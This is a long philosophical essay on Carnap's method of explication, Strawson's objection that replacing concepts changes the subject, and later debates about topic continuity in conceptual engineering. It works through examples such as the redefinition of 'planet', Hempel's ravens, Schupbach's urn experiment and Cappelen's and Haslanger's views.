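Pinder calls an explication full if the inquirer stops using the old concept in the inquiry, and partial if she uses the old and new concepts side by side. Use outside the inquiry doesn't matter, so a physicist who has fully explicated "warmer" may still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. If she also uses "warmer" when she theorises about pressure and volume, her explication is only partial.

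The puzzle about the plate disappears only in a full explication, which removes the words needed to state it. A physicist who keeps the old concept alongside the new one can still ask whether the plate is really warm and look for an answer, so Strawson's charge does not apply to her.

Sometimes there is a good reason to drop the old concept. Astronomers found several rocky and icy bodies with orbits and sizes quite like Pluto's, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto. The existing concept of a planet did not settle whether Eris was a tenth planet, so they replaced it. They did not change the subject, because they wanted a principled classification of bodies in the solar system rather than an account of why the old concept left people unsure.

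A scientific explicator puts fruitfulness first and keeps the new concept only as similar to the old one as fruitfulness allows. Strawson thought that the new concept therefore has a narrower range of uses, and that the puzzles come from the uses it has lost. This can happen with the puzzle about dreams. Psychologists might use "tacit knowledge", roughly, for information stored in some part of the mind, such as the visual system, whether or not the information is true. Your visual system probably contains such information about the room you are in, even if you can't rule out that you are having a vivid dream. So if "know" meant "have tacit knowledge", the argument about dreams would seem to fail. But this would not reassure someone who worried that she might be dreaming. Pinder accepts a moderate form of Strawson's charge, that replacing a concept that causes a philosophical problem with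 one designed for science will typically change the subject.

### When the new concept stays close

Other explicators reverse the priorities. They want the new concept to be as close to the old one as possible in the respects that matter, and accept whatever fruitfulness that allows. Pinder takes this distinction from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who names this kind of explication after Paul Oppenheim. Oppenheim wrote about it with John Kemeny in 1952. Strawson did not accuse these explicators of changing the subject. He thought they could help to solve a puzzle, but their new concepts contributed little to the solution.

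Pinder illustrates this with the plate. He calls a thing "standard-warm" if a typical healthy person at room temperature would have a certain sensation on touching it, though he admits that this definition is too loose for a finished explicatum. The concept gives us a reason to say that just one of Jessica and Luke is wrong, since what matters is how the plate would feel to the typical person. It also explains why neither seemed wrong, because both look like typical healthy people and we forget that healthy people can feel different things in the same circumstances.

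This solves the original puzzle only if "warm" works like "standard-warm" in this respect, and someone has to show that it does. They might point out, for example, that Luke would withdraw his remark if he learned that his hands were unusually hot. But showing that we judge warmth by what a typical person would feel already solves the puzzle, so the definition of "standard-warm" is unnecessary. Without that explanation, the definition gives them only a fact about a word they made up. Strawson wrote that the remarks connecting the new concept to the old one "give life and meaning to the whole enterprise", and that the constructed concept remains "ancillary".

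Strawson still saw a use for constructed concepts as objects of comparison. Schroeder and Preston argue that they help because of how they differ from ordinary concepts. In elementary logic, the order of two statements joined by "and" makes no difference, but in ordinary speech "she took the pills and fell ill" suggests something different from "she fell ill and took the pills". Someone who knows the logician's "and" may notice more readily that order often matters in ordinary speech. Strawson warned that ordinary concepts behave in extremely diverse ways, and that people who attend only to the few kinds of behaviour a formal system can display may miss the rest.

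Strawson's complaint here is a matter of degree, and is harder to assess than the charge of changing the subject. We might never have thought of the typical person without trying to define warmth exactly. The definition would then have helped us find the solution, even if the solution does not depend on it.

### Describing instead of replacing

Strawson's own method was to describe "the complex patterns of logical behaviour which the concepts of daily life exhibit". He had become famous in 1950 for using it against Bertrand Russell's analysis of the word "the". Russell held that "the F is G" means that there is one and only one F, and that it is G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Strawson's objection with someone who stands by the family car and says to the family, "The car will not start." The speaker uses "the car" to let them pick out what the speaker is talking about,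 not to tell them that there is a car, which they already know. Strawson thought the difference between these two uses was obvious to anyone who reflects on how they speak, and that no theory should deny it.

Schroeder and Preston compare the two methods on Carl Hempel's puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". If any instance of a generalisation confirms it, a white shoe confirms the second statement, and so it also confirms that all ravens are black. The philosopher Paul Horwich accepts this. He explicates "confirms" as "raises the probability of", holds that the shoe raises the probability that all ravens are black by a negligible amount, and suggests that we mistake negligible support for none.

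Schroeder instead describes how people treat evidence. Scientists looking for laws would not take one alcoholic French postman to confirm that all French postmen are alcoholics. Their observations are also more like drawing objects from many bags whose likely contents they already know than like drawing at random from one big bag. A wardrobe that certainly contains no birds can't contain a white raven, so finding a white shoe in it is no evidence about ravens.

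Both solutions have the form that Strawson asked for, since each explains what went wrong and why it was hard to see. Schroeder and Preston object that Horwich has changed the subject, because scientists regard many observations as irrelevant, while on the probability account virtually every observation counts for or against a hypothesis. The objection is less damaging than it looks, because Horwich could include the wardrobe in his calculation. If you are certain in advance that the wardrobe contains no ravens, finding a white shoe there need not change the probability. Still, his reason for calculating this way comes from the description of how people gather evidence, which is roughly what Strawson would have expected.

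Describing a concept cannot settle a question that our use of the concept leaves open. Schroeder and Preston mention a machine imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit that turns one person into two indistinguishable copies. They think there is no correct answer to whether both copies are the original person, because we developed our concept of a person for a world without such machines. That may be all a philosopher needs to know, but the astronomers would have learned only that the word "planet" didn't settle the case of Eris. Describing how people use "warm" would not have produced the gas laws either.

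The results of description are also harder to pass on. A student can learn the concept of temperature without ever wondering whether a plate is really warm, but someone puzzled about warmth has to follow the explanation herself before the puzzle goes away. Description also depends on several assumptions, including that philosophers can discover the rules for a concept by reflecting on how people talk. Schroeder and Preston say that Carnap and his followers have not shown these assumptions to be untenable, which is a fairly weak defence of them.

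### Why the complaint reaches operational definitions

A concept designed for science has a narrower purpose than the everyday concept it replaces. A strict operational definition has an even narrower purpose, because it only has to specify when observers should apply a word, while a scientific concept such as temperature has to be usable in many laws.

An operational definition can very easily remove a puzzle without solving it. Suppose a man says he is happy, while his friends, who see him drinking alone and snapping at his children, say he isn't. He seems to be the best judge of his own life, and they seem to have good evidence. We might wonder whether there is any fact about his happiness. If we define happiness as a person's answer to the Cantril Ladder, the puzzle disappears. He said 8, so he is happier than someone who said 6, and his friends' evidence is irrelevant. But the definition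 doesn't tell us how far people can be wrong about their own happiness, or why his friends' evidence seemed to count.

A researcher who takes the ladder score as a sign of happiness keeps using the ordinary concept alongside the new one, as in a partial explication, and so doesn't change the subject. Strawson's point about explanation then applies to her, because she depends on work like the experiment by Nilsson and colleagues to connect the score with happiness. But she can't delete the score afterwards, as one can delete the definition of "standard-warm". Strawson was writing about puzzles that people can solve by understanding their concepts better, and understanding the word "happy" better would not reveal how Finns rate their lives.

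A teacher who wants to know whether an AI model understands proofs is not facing a paradox either, so a benchmark builder who answers her using the test's sense of "understands" makes no puzzle disappear. But the link between concepts and purposes in Strawson's essay still applies. The teacher uses the phrase "understands proofs" partly to decide whom she can trust to mark them, whereas the builder wants to compare models. A test can rank models well without showing which of them would notice a mistake in an unusual proof.

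## Do the replies to Strawson succeed?

Carnap replied to Strawson in the same 1963 volume, and other philosophers have replied since. Some hold that an explicator need not account for the old concept once a better one is available. Others think she must, and try to show how a result about the new concept can answer a question about the old one.

### The pocketknife and the microtome

Carnap compared natural language to "a crude, primitive pocketknife, very useful for a hundred different purposes". But a bacteriologist who has to cut very thin slices for the microscope uses a microtome, which is built for that job, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Carnap thought Strawson was making the same strange accusation against people who explicate.

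Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, replied that nobody criticises the bacteriologist for using a microtome instead of a pocketknife, because her problem was never about the pocketknife. Strawson had in mind people who want to understand a concept they already use. They are like someone who wants to learn how to handle the knife, and a microtome doesn't help with that. Pinder adds that even if working with the microtome could teach this person about the knife, they would first need to know in detail how using one relates to using the other.

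Carnap's analogy does hold when the question is about something other than the concept the explicator replaces. For example, the worry that I might be dreaming is about knowledge, but it also involves the idea of sensory experience. A philosopher can explicate "sensory experience" to state the worry more clearly, as Pinder notes, and the puzzle about knowledge remains.

Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems come from vague language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his reply, restating a problem more exactly may make it disappear, but that is no loss if the problem was only a product of confused language. One of his examples was Zeno's paradoxes. In one of these, a runner crossing a room must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Each of these infinitely many stages takes some time, so it seems that the runner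 never arrives.

Kemp (2023), in *Carnap, Quine, and Williamson*, notes that mathematicians and physicists could give a satisfying answer to Zeno's paradox of the runner only in the nineteenth century, after they had worked out exact concepts such as the limit. If the first half of the distance takes one second and the runner keeps a steady speed, the stages take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 seconds and so on. The sum gets as close as you like to 2 but never exceeds it, so the runner arrives after two seconds.

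This answer meets both of Strawson's demands. It identifies the faulty step, the assumption that infinitely many stages must take forever, and explains why that step seemed sound, since adding the same amount repeatedly does produce a total without limit. But we can still ask in ordinary words whether the runner arrives, and the exact concept helps us answer yes. Zeno's paradox is therefore a better example of an exact concept working alongside ordinary ones than of a problem that vanishes with the old language.

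Schroeder and Preston also dispute Carnap's claim that such puzzles reveal a fault in how people use words. People had talked about motion without trouble until a philosopher misinterpreted what they said. Someone can use a word well without being able to explain its meaning, just as most people who speak grammatically could not write a grammar. Schroeder and Preston also doubt that anyone can build a language in which philosophical puzzles never arise. Gottlob Frege designed his logic to be exact, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him it contained a contradiction.

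Carnap gave a stronger reply when he said that scientific and everyday concepts differ only in degree. Expressions such as "at 4:30 p.m." were once technical and are now part of ordinary speech. But Strawson could accept this. Pinder points out that the charge of changing the subject requires only a new concept that does not give rise to the old puzzle, not a sharp line between the two kinds of concept.

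### Carrying a result back to the old concept

Maher wanted to defend explication, and thought Carnap had failed to explain how an exact language could help someone whose question is about an ordinary concept. His own proposal starts from a sentence in ordinary language that may or may not be true. The explicator replaces its vague concepts with exact ones and finds out whether the new sentence is true. That does not settle the original question, but Maher thinks it can help in three ways:

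- Writing the new sentence often shows that the old one was ambiguous or incomplete.
- If the new concepts have matched the old ones well in other cases, they will probably match here too.
- The explicator can translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still seems sound.

Maher's example is a claim by the philosopher Jean Nicod, who held that finding something that is both F and G makes it more probable that all F are G. For instance, finding a black raven makes it more probable that all ravens are black. When Maher tried to make "more probable" exact, he saw that Nicod had left out what we already know, which affects how any evidence bears on a claim. He chose to examine the case in which we have no background evidence. He then defined a mathematical function to represent confirmation and proved that Nicod's claim is false for this function. Since he had argued that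 the function agrees with the ordinary concept in other cases, he took this as a reason to think that the ordinary claim is false as well.

In an earlier paper that Schroeder and Preston quote, Maher explained the proof in ordinary words, using unicorns as an example. By the usual convention in logic, "All unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it is almost certainly true. If we discovered a white unicorn, a unicorn of another colour would seem less incredible, so we would become less confident that all unicorns are white.

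Observing something that is both F and G can make "All F are G" less probable. Suppose we are 99% sure that there are no unicorns, and think that if there are any, it is equally likely that all of them are white or that only half are. "All unicorns are white" counts as true if there are none, so its probability is 0.99 + 0.005, or 0.995. Now we come across a white unicorn. This rules out the possibility that there are none, and a white one was twice as likely to turn up if they are all white, so the probability falls to two-thirds.

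Schroeder and Preston object that the example relies on background evidence, namely our knowledge that unicorns probably don't exist. They add that it doesn't help with Hempel's puzzle about ravens and white shoes, since we know that ravens exist. Both objections are right, but the example still refutes Nicod's original, unrestricted claim, and anyone can follow it without knowing Maher's function.

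Schroeder and Preston's more general objection is a dilemma. If the new concept differs considerably from the old one, the proof may depend on the difference, and then it tells us nothing about the old concept. If the difference is too small to affect the proof, we could have argued about the old concept directly. They also distrust the inference from clear cases to unclear ones. People usually explicate a concept because it gives no clear answer in the case that interests them, and agreement in the clear cases is then weak evidence about the unclear one. For example, thermometer readings match how warm kettles and ice feel to us. If two baths feel equally warm, their readings may still differ, but it would be odd to say that the readings show which one feels warmer.

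The dilemma is less persuasive as an objection to translating proofs. A new concept can differ from the old one in a way that matters for finding an argument but not for the argument itself. Maher's function assigns exact numbers to confirmation, which ordinary speakers don't do, and those numbers made a proof possible. The unicorn argument requires only that the probability go down. Perhaps someone could have found it without the mathematics, but omitting the mathematics from the final argument would not show that it was unnecessary for finding it.

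Pinder answers that Maher's method works only while both concepts stay in use. To conclude anything about ordinary confirmation, we have to use the ordinary concept alongside the exact one, which makes the explication partial. Pinder argues that even an explicator who has replaced the old concept, and brings it back only for this argument, is using both concepts in the argument. Strawson aimed his charge of changing the subject at people who drop the old concept, so Maher has described a way of explicating that avoids the charge, but he has not refuted it.

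Maher's method does count against Strawson's milder complaint, that a constructed concept which stays close to the old one is merely ancillary. The explicator has to prove a result for the new concept before she can translate it back to the old one, so the new concept is essential. Strawson was still right that someone has to explain how the two concepts are related, since otherwise we would have no reason to trust the translation.

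### A test with two urns

One way to find out how closely two concepts match is to ask people to apply the old one. Schupbach (2010), in *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, did this for the idea that some hypotheses explain a fact better than others, and he later presented such experiments as an answer to Strawson. The measure he favoured came from his work with Jan Sprenger. Schupbach and Sprenger (2014), in *Explanatory Power and Explanatory Justice*, describe it as an explication in Carnap's sense. The explicandum is a hypothesis's power to make a fact less surprising, and the explicatum is

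E(e,h) = [Pr(h|e) − Pr(h|¬e)] / [Pr(h|e) + Pr(h|¬e)]

Here e is the fact and h is the hypothesis. Pr(h|e) is the probability of the hypothesis given the fact, and Pr(h|¬e) is its probability if the fact had not occurred. The values run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the hypothesis is irrelevant to the fact.

Schupbach individually interviewed 26 students at the University of Pittsburgh. He showed each of them two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. He flipped a coin to choose an urn, without telling the student the result, and drew ten balls from it one by one without replacement. After each draw, the student marked a line running from "extremely poor explanation" to "extremely good explanation" to show how well "urn A was chosen" explained all the results so far, and did the same for urn B. The students also estimated the relevant probabilities.

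Suppose the first ball is black. Urn A yields a black ball 30 times in 40 and urn B 15 times in 40, so black is twice as likely from A, and the probability of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the ball had been white, the probability of A would have been 10/35, or 2/7. So

E = (2/3 − 2/7) / (2/3 + 2/7) = (8/21) / (20/21) = 0.4

A student who agreed exactly with the measure would put the mark two-fifths of the way from the middle of the line to its good end. Other measures would put it elsewhere for the same ball. Karl Popper's measure, (Pr(e|h) − Pr(e)) / (Pr(e|h) + Pr(e)), gives (0.75 − 0.5625) / (0.75 + 0.5625), or about 0.14. Subtracting Pr(e) from Pr(e|h) gives about 0.19. All three measures imply that urn A explains the black ball to some extent.

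Schupbach compared six measures by how far their values lay from the students' marks. He did not rely on correlation, because a measure can rise and fall with people's judgements and still be much too high every time. According to his summary, which Pinder quotes, the values of E were on average closer to the judgements than those of any rival. E's average signed difference from the judgements was also the nearest to zero, but this means less by itself because large overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

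The experiment is evidence that E matches how people use "explains" in a game of chance, and it makes the kind of argument Maher described more credible for similar cases. It provides little evidence that E matches usage in other kinds of cases. The choice of urn helps cause the colours that are drawn, so the hypothesis that makes the colours less surprising also explains them. But a falling barometer makes a storm less surprising without explaining it, and E would still give the barometer a high score. We could restrict E to hypotheses that are candidate explanations, but we would need the ordinary concept of explanation to identify them.

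Ordinary use may also not settle some cases. Schupbach and Sprenger discuss a fair coin that lands tails ten times in a row. The hypothesis that the coin is fair explains the ten tails badly, so it gets a negative score on their measure. If we add a thousand unrelated facts about dice to what the hypothesis has to explain, the score moves towards zero, because the coin is irrelevant to most of the list. Their critics Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori think the score should stay as low as before, since otherwise one could improve a bad explanation just by adding irrelevant facts. Schupbach and Sprenger answer that the ten tails are as badly explained as ever, and only the longer list gets a better score. Both sides accept the same informal description of the concept. Hardly anyone outside this debate has had a reason to ask how well a fair coin explains ten tails and a thousand facts about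 dice, so asking more people might not tell us who is right.

Even a perfect fit would not refute Strawson, because he never denied that we can find out how similar two concepts are. Pinder considers what the experiment adds to each type of explication. An explicator who puts scientific fruitfulness first will overrule the evidence of similarity wherever the two conflict, as physicists do when a room feels warmer than it is. If she puts similarity first, Strawson can say that the experiment describes how people use the old word, which he considered the essential part of the work.

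Whether this makes the explication itself unimportant depends on what we count as part of it. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, treat explication as a process that begins with clarifying the old concept. If the comparison is part of that process, its importance is no reason to play down explication. Pinder thinks that whether we count the comparison as part of explication is little more than a question of terminology, which seems right, since the same work has to be done either way.

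### Improving a concept instead of describing it

Another reply is that Strawson judged explication by the wrong aim. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, distinguishes describing the concepts we have from improving them for the sake of inquiry. He thinks philosophers' intuitions are useful evidence for a description, along with linguistic and psychological studies of how people use words. Carnap proposed tests to establish what speakers mean from their responses, and recommended clarifying a concept before replacing it. So he and Strawson could have agreed to start by clarifying the concepts we have.

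Justus objects to philosophers using intuitions to decide which concepts we should have. We can explain how sight tells us about a table, through light reaching our eyes and signals reaching the brain. Justus argues that nobody has explained in a similar way how intuitions could tell us about the world, and that explication has a much better record because it follows scientific practice.

Justus's main example is ecological stability, a successor to the old idea of a balance of nature. Ecologists have explicated it in different ways. In mathematical models, a community of species at equilibrium is stable if it stays close to that state after a small enough disturbance. In field studies, some ecologists divide a community's average total biomass by its standard deviation over time. For example, a meadow that averages 500 grams of plants per square metre scores 10 if the standard deviation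 is 50, and 5 if it is 100. This ratio is much easier to measure, but, as he points out, it leaves out how a community responds to disturbance, which seems indispensable to the concept.

A conservationist therefore can't learn from the score of 10 whether the meadow would recover from a drought. The score may be excellent for comparing meadows, and it may even predict recovery, but someone would have to show that. An improved concept can change the subject for someone whose question depended on a part of the old concept that the explicator left out. Justus has a good argument against letting intuitions dictate the concepts of science, but Strawson had already allowed scientists to replace their concepts.

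Dutilh Novaes and Reck likewise write that, on the surface, the charge of changing the subject misses the point of explication, which does not aim to give a faithful account of the old concept. They think the deeper disagreement is over whether scientific exactness improves on the know-how in traditional practices, including ordinary language. To show that it can, they cite simple predictive formulas from statistics. In one study that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, trained counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students after interviewing each one for 45 minutes. They could also consult the student's school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

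The formula did not change the subject, because the counsellors and the formula both predicted the students' end-of-year grades, which did not depend on the predictions. Dutilh Novaes and Reck acknowledge that such formulas are used to answer the same questions that people put to the experts, and that the formulas' main purpose is not to form concepts. The example shows that an exact method can answer an old question better. Strawson's worry would arise if the college then defined a "promising student" as one who scores high on the formula. The score would then also determine which answers count as correct, so nobody could discover that the formula had overlooked a promising student.

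Dutilh Novaes and Reck are more worried by a conflict between two of Carnap's requirements, similarity and fruitfulness. An explicatum has to be similar enough to the explicandum to be about the same thing, yet it is fruitful only if it reveals something that the explicandum could not. The conflict resembles the older paradox of analysis. If an analysis has exactly the same meaning as the original concept, it seems to tell us nothing new, and if its meaning is different, it seems to be wrong. Carnap reasonably avoided the paradox by not requiring the two concepts to be the same, but we still have to decide how much difference is too much. Dutilh Novaes and Reck suggest that continuity of purpose may be the best guide, an idea that some theories of topic continuity try to develop.

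Quine was more willing than Carnap to let the old concept go. Maher quotes Quine's remark that "explication is elimination". The appeal of this view is clear with a word like "heap". Taking one grain from a heap never seems to turn it into something else, but if we keep taking grains away, we end up calling a single grain a heap. We avoid this paradox if we only count grains. Kemp explains that, for scientific purposes, Carnap and Quine would replace such words or stop using them. We could drop "big", for example, and make do with "bigger than".

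Strawson would still want to know why it seemed that one grain could never matter, and counting grains doesn't explain that. Elimination works well when we can say exactly what we needed the old concept for, as mathematicians could with ordered pairs, but less well with a word like "person". Quine said that such words go vague where we have not needed them, and that when a need arises we adopt a convention, "or receive a disguised one from the Supreme Court". A court could rule on which of two copies made by Parfit's machine owns the original person's house. But the ruling would hardly reassure someone who is about to step into the machine and wants to know whether she will survive.

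Maher points out that Carnap meant the explicatum to replace the explicandum only in the contexts it was designed for. He writes that replacing "John will probably be late" with a statement of exact probability would be neither possible nor desirable. This restriction makes explication much more reasonable, but Schroeder and Preston note that it also weakens the claim that the new concept serves the same purposes as the old one. The new concept serves only some of those purposes, and the puzzle may come from the others.

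### When replacement changes the subject

Pinder's own test is whether the original puzzle also arises for the new concept. Take the argument that I don't know I am sitting in my armchair because I might be dreaming. On a contextualist account of knowledge, the standard for knowing something depends on the conversation. In everyday talk I know that I am in my armchair, but once someone raises the possibility that I am dreaming, the standard rises and I no longer count as knowing. If we replace "know" with a concept defined in this way, we can still construct the argument. Each step is sound in some conversation, but the whole argument isn't sound in any single conversation, and we may be misled because we don't notice the standard shift. So a philosopher could drop the old concept entirely without changing the subject, and the new one might help her solve the puzzle.

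With other concepts, the puzzle doesn't arise. A reliabilist account says, roughly, that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, such as normal eyesight in good light. My belief that I am in my armchair may pass this test even if I could not tell my experience from a vivid dream. If a philosopher replaces "know" with the reliabilist concept, she has changed the subject, even though she designed the concept for philosophy rather than science. She hasn't explained why it seemed that I don't know where I am sitting. If she keeps both concepts, she can argue from their similarities that ordinary knowledge doesn't require me to rule out the dream either.

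Because of cases like these, Pinder accepts Strawson's charge only in its moderate form, that fully replacing a concept with one designed for science typically changes the subject. In a partial explication, the new concept may even be essential to answering the old question.

The verdict also depends on what the philosopher wants to find out. Some philosophers care less about the concept of knowledge than about knowledge itself, the state that the word picks out. They could replace the concept without changing the subject if they had good evidence that the new one picks out the same state. But to get that evidence, they may need to understand the state independently, and then the replacement adds little. Others want to classify all the states people can be in with respect to the truth, including belief, justified belief and knowledge. They can replace "knowledge" much more freely, and the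 charge of changing the subject would apply only if the new concept were no longer about such states, as when someone replaces "knowledge" with "truth". Pinder has no objection to one person pursuing all these projects, but that person will probably have to explicate "knowledge" differently for each.

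## When does a revised concept still answer the original question?

Pinder's test is whether the old puzzle also arises for the new concept, so it works only where there is a puzzle, and most questions don't involve one. In 2005, the usual answer to the question of how many planets orbit the Sun was nine. In 2006 astronomers adopted a new definition of "planet", and since then the usual answer has been eight. They may have corrected the old answer, or they may have answered a different question.

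Philosophers discuss such cases as part of conceptual engineering, the current name for assessing and revising concepts. Explication is one form of it. These philosophers want to explain when a revised concept is still about what the old one was about, a condition they call topic continuity.

### From one complaint to a general problem

Strawson complained about people who offer scientific concepts to someone who wants to understand everyday ones. In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen extended the complaint to anyone who gives an existing word a new meaning. The worry, as McPherson and Plunkett (2021) explain in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, is that even a successful revision changes the subject instead of giving us a better way to talk about the old one.

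In 2000, Sally Haslanger proposed to define a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She recognized that revisionary projects are "in danger of providing answers to questions that weren't being asked" (quoted in Koch 2021, *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*). On her definition, a society that ended this subordination would have no women in it. Someone who had asked whether women would be happier in such a society would be unlikely to accept that as an answer.

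Koch points out that this worry differs somewhat from Strawson's. Strawson wanted philosophers to illuminate the concepts people already have, so he thought any replacement changed the subject. Haslanger and Cappelen accept that some revisions are legitimate and ask when a revision goes too far. They therefore need topics to be coarser than concepts, so that two slightly different concepts can share a topic.

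### Which questions about Pluto changed

Some questions about Pluto don't involve the concept of a planet. Its mass, composition and orbital period didn't change when astronomers voted on the definition of "planet".

The question of whether Eris was a tenth planet did involve the concept of a planet. Under the new definition the answer is no, but it would be misleading to say it had always been no, because the old concept did not settle the question.

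The astronomers replaced the question of whether Pluto is a planet. That question had a settled answer, because people learned the word "planet" from a list that included Pluto. A writer who counted nine planets in 1990 and one who counted eight in 2010 could have agreed on the facts about every object in the solar system.

Pinder counts the astronomers' explication as fruitful because it gave them the principled classification they had wanted. Carnap instead measured fruitfulness by the laws a concept helps to state.

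The change troubled people who had wanted something else from the concept. Many who had learned at school that there were nine planets heard that Pluto had lost its status, as though Pluto itself had changed. Some planetary scientists also objected, because they wanted to group bodies by their own properties, whereas the condition that a planet has cleared its neighbourhood concerns what surrounds it. Two identical bodies could be classified differently because of where they orbit.

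### Can a topic survive a change of meaning?

Cappelen thinks a revised concept can still answer the original question. In his essay in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020), he starts from how we report what others say. Suppose a teacher says "Jill is smart", comparing Jill with her class, and an aunt says the same, comparing her with the rest of the family. Their standards differ, so strictly their sentences differ in content, but we would still report that both of them said that Jill is smart. Cappelen concludes that people can say the same thing with somewhat different meanings, and that a word can therefore keep its topic when someone revises its meaning. If "family" comes to cover more kinds of household, people before and after the change are all talking about families.

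By this standard the astronomers did not change the subject, because it sounds natural to say that they used to think Pluto was a planet and now deny it, as if they had been talking about the same thing throughout.

Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, accepts this as a reply to someone who relies on ordinary judgements about who is talking about what, but not as a reply to a theorist. The theorist knows that the astronomers of 1990 and 2010 applied "planet" to different ranges of objects, so "Pluto is a planet" in the old sense and "Pluto is not a planet" in the new one can both be true. Insisting that they were both talking about planets only repeats the ordinary way of speaking, without explaining why we should count this as a real disagreement.

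Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, replies that Sundell wants something that stays constant through the change, and that there is rarely any such thing. Following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, he says that a tree or a society remains the same one over time because its stages are causally connected, and hardly ever because it keeps some special feature. He thinks a topic lasts in the same way, as later uses of a word grow out of earlier ones. He adds that people in a conversation help settle whether they are on the same topic, and that the answer can vary with the interests of whoever is interpreting them. A philosopher who cares only about strict content may find no disagreement, but Cappelen sees no reason to rank that philosopher above the many people who care deeply about ordinary disagreements.

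This history alone does not seem enough to make two uses share a topic. "Meat" once meant food in general, and an unbroken chain of speakers links that use to ours. Yet someone who asked in the old sense whether there was any meat in the house would not learn the answer from hearing that there was no beef or pork. Cappelen could say that nobody interested in that question would count the two uses as one topic, but then sameness of topic would depend on people's interests rather than on the history. Tristram McPherson, in a comment that Cappelen reports, was tempted to accept the whole account as a theory of the everyday phrase "same topic" and conclude that theorists need something more interesting.

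Others object that Cappelen's framework describes revision in terms of words and the world, without using concepts. Sawyer argues in *The role of concepts in fixing language* that we need concepts to explain how a topic continues. But we would still have to decide whether a concept of planet that excludes Pluto is the one people had before.

### Doing the same job

A popular alternative is that a revised concept keeps the subject if it does the same job as the old one. Sundell offers this as an example of the kind of theory he wants, and Haslanger and Amie Thomasson have both defended versions of it. In her essay in the collection edited by Burgess and colleagues, Thomasson compares concepts with tools. We can hold a concept's function fixed and redesign the concept to serve it better, as an engineer might redesign a toaster. We can also ask, separately, which functions our concepts should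 serve.

Astronomers' revised concept of "planet" is a more reliable way to pick out the main bodies that orbit the Sun. If that was the original concept's purpose, the revision kept the subject, but if the purpose was to name the members of a familiar list, the revision changed it.

Cappelen rejects the view because he doubts that words and concepts have functions at all. He also argues that if they do, a reformer may want to change those functions. We could use "family" for a slightly different purpose and still be talking about families. In reply to the general challenge, Thomasson says we shouldn't expect to discover a single correct standard for sameness of topic, because we can negotiate how to use the word "topic" itself. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open who takes part in the negotiation, and the person who asked the original question may not be included.

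The practical difficulty is that people often use one word for several purposes. Suppose cooks began to use "salt" for anything that makes food taste salty, including potassium chloride, a common substitute for table salt. The new concept would serve them as well as the old one. But a patient on a low-sodium diet might be told that a soup contains salt when she could safely eat it.

Veit and Browning (2026), in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, imagine an engaged couple, Brian and Alex, who disagree about which relatives count as family and so about whom to invite to the wedding. Analysing the word more carefully won't settle the guest list, so they have to say what they want the concept for. Veit and Browning distinguish revisions that serve science from revisions that serve moral or political aims, and argue that these aims can require different changes to the same concept. Their main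 examples are health and animal welfare. Some disputes over a concept might end if both sides noticed that they wanted it for different purposes.

McPherson and Plunkett turn this variety into a theory. They list several things that people may want a revised word to preserve. Some concern communication, such as whether speakers still understand one another and whether we can still report what earlier speakers believed. Others concern what the word represents, including whether people can still use it to talk about what mattered to them before. People may also want the conclusions they habitually draw with the word to remain safe. Each of these can be preserved to different degrees, and the interests of the people in a conversation determine how much each one counts and how much continuity is enough.

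Their example is the philosopher Peter Railton's proposal about "good". Roughly, something is good for you if a version of you who knew nearly everything and reasoned perfectly about means and ends would want you, as you are, to want it. Suppose people could adopt this definition without misunderstanding one another, but the word then stopped guiding their decisions. For people who use "good" mainly to decide how to live, the topic would have changed. Suppose instead that the word still guided decisions but regularly caused confusion. People who mainly want to discuss values and coordinate with one another could fairly say that the topic had changed in this case but not in the first.

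The revised concept of "planet" also preserves some old inferences and loses others. We can still infer that a planet is round and orbits the Sun, but no longer that a round body orbiting the Sun is a planet. We can still report that astronomers in 1990 believed there were nine planets, though they now sound mistaken. This may be enough continuity for an astronomer who wants a stable classification, but perhaps not for a teacher with old textbooks.

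One objection is that the theory gives power to people with bad interests. Someone could insist that a revised word keeps its topic only if it continues to encourage racist inferences. McPherson and Plunkett accept that this could affect what counts as the same topic in that conversation, but they deny that it would make the racist word worth keeping, because topic continuity is only one of many considerations.

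Their theory also serves people who are discussing whether to adopt a revision, such as astronomers at a conference. But when we judge an answer, the interests of the person who asked are the ones that matter, whether or not she was at the conference. Using her interests makes the theory less general but more useful, because we can often find out why someone wanted to know.

### When the question was about the thing

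A revision may also keep the subject the same if the original question was about a thing rather than a concept. People asked for water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and they wanted the stuff in the river, whatever it turned out to be. Philosophers who follow Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam hold that a word like "water" refers to whatever stands in the right causal and historical relation to our uses of it. On this view, chemists who changed what people believed about water were still answering questions about water.

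Haslanger takes a view of this kind in her essay for Burgess and colleagues. She distinguishes improving our grasp of what a concept already picks out from changing what it picks out. One of her examples is William III of England, who believed that England could avoid war with France. He had no idea that nuclear war was possible, so he could not have wondered about it. We can distinguish kinds of war that he could not, but in an important sense we share his broad concept of war. She also thinks that people who did not count forced sex within marriage as rape were wrong about rape, not merely using a different concept. If so, correcting them does not change the subject, however much their usage has to change.

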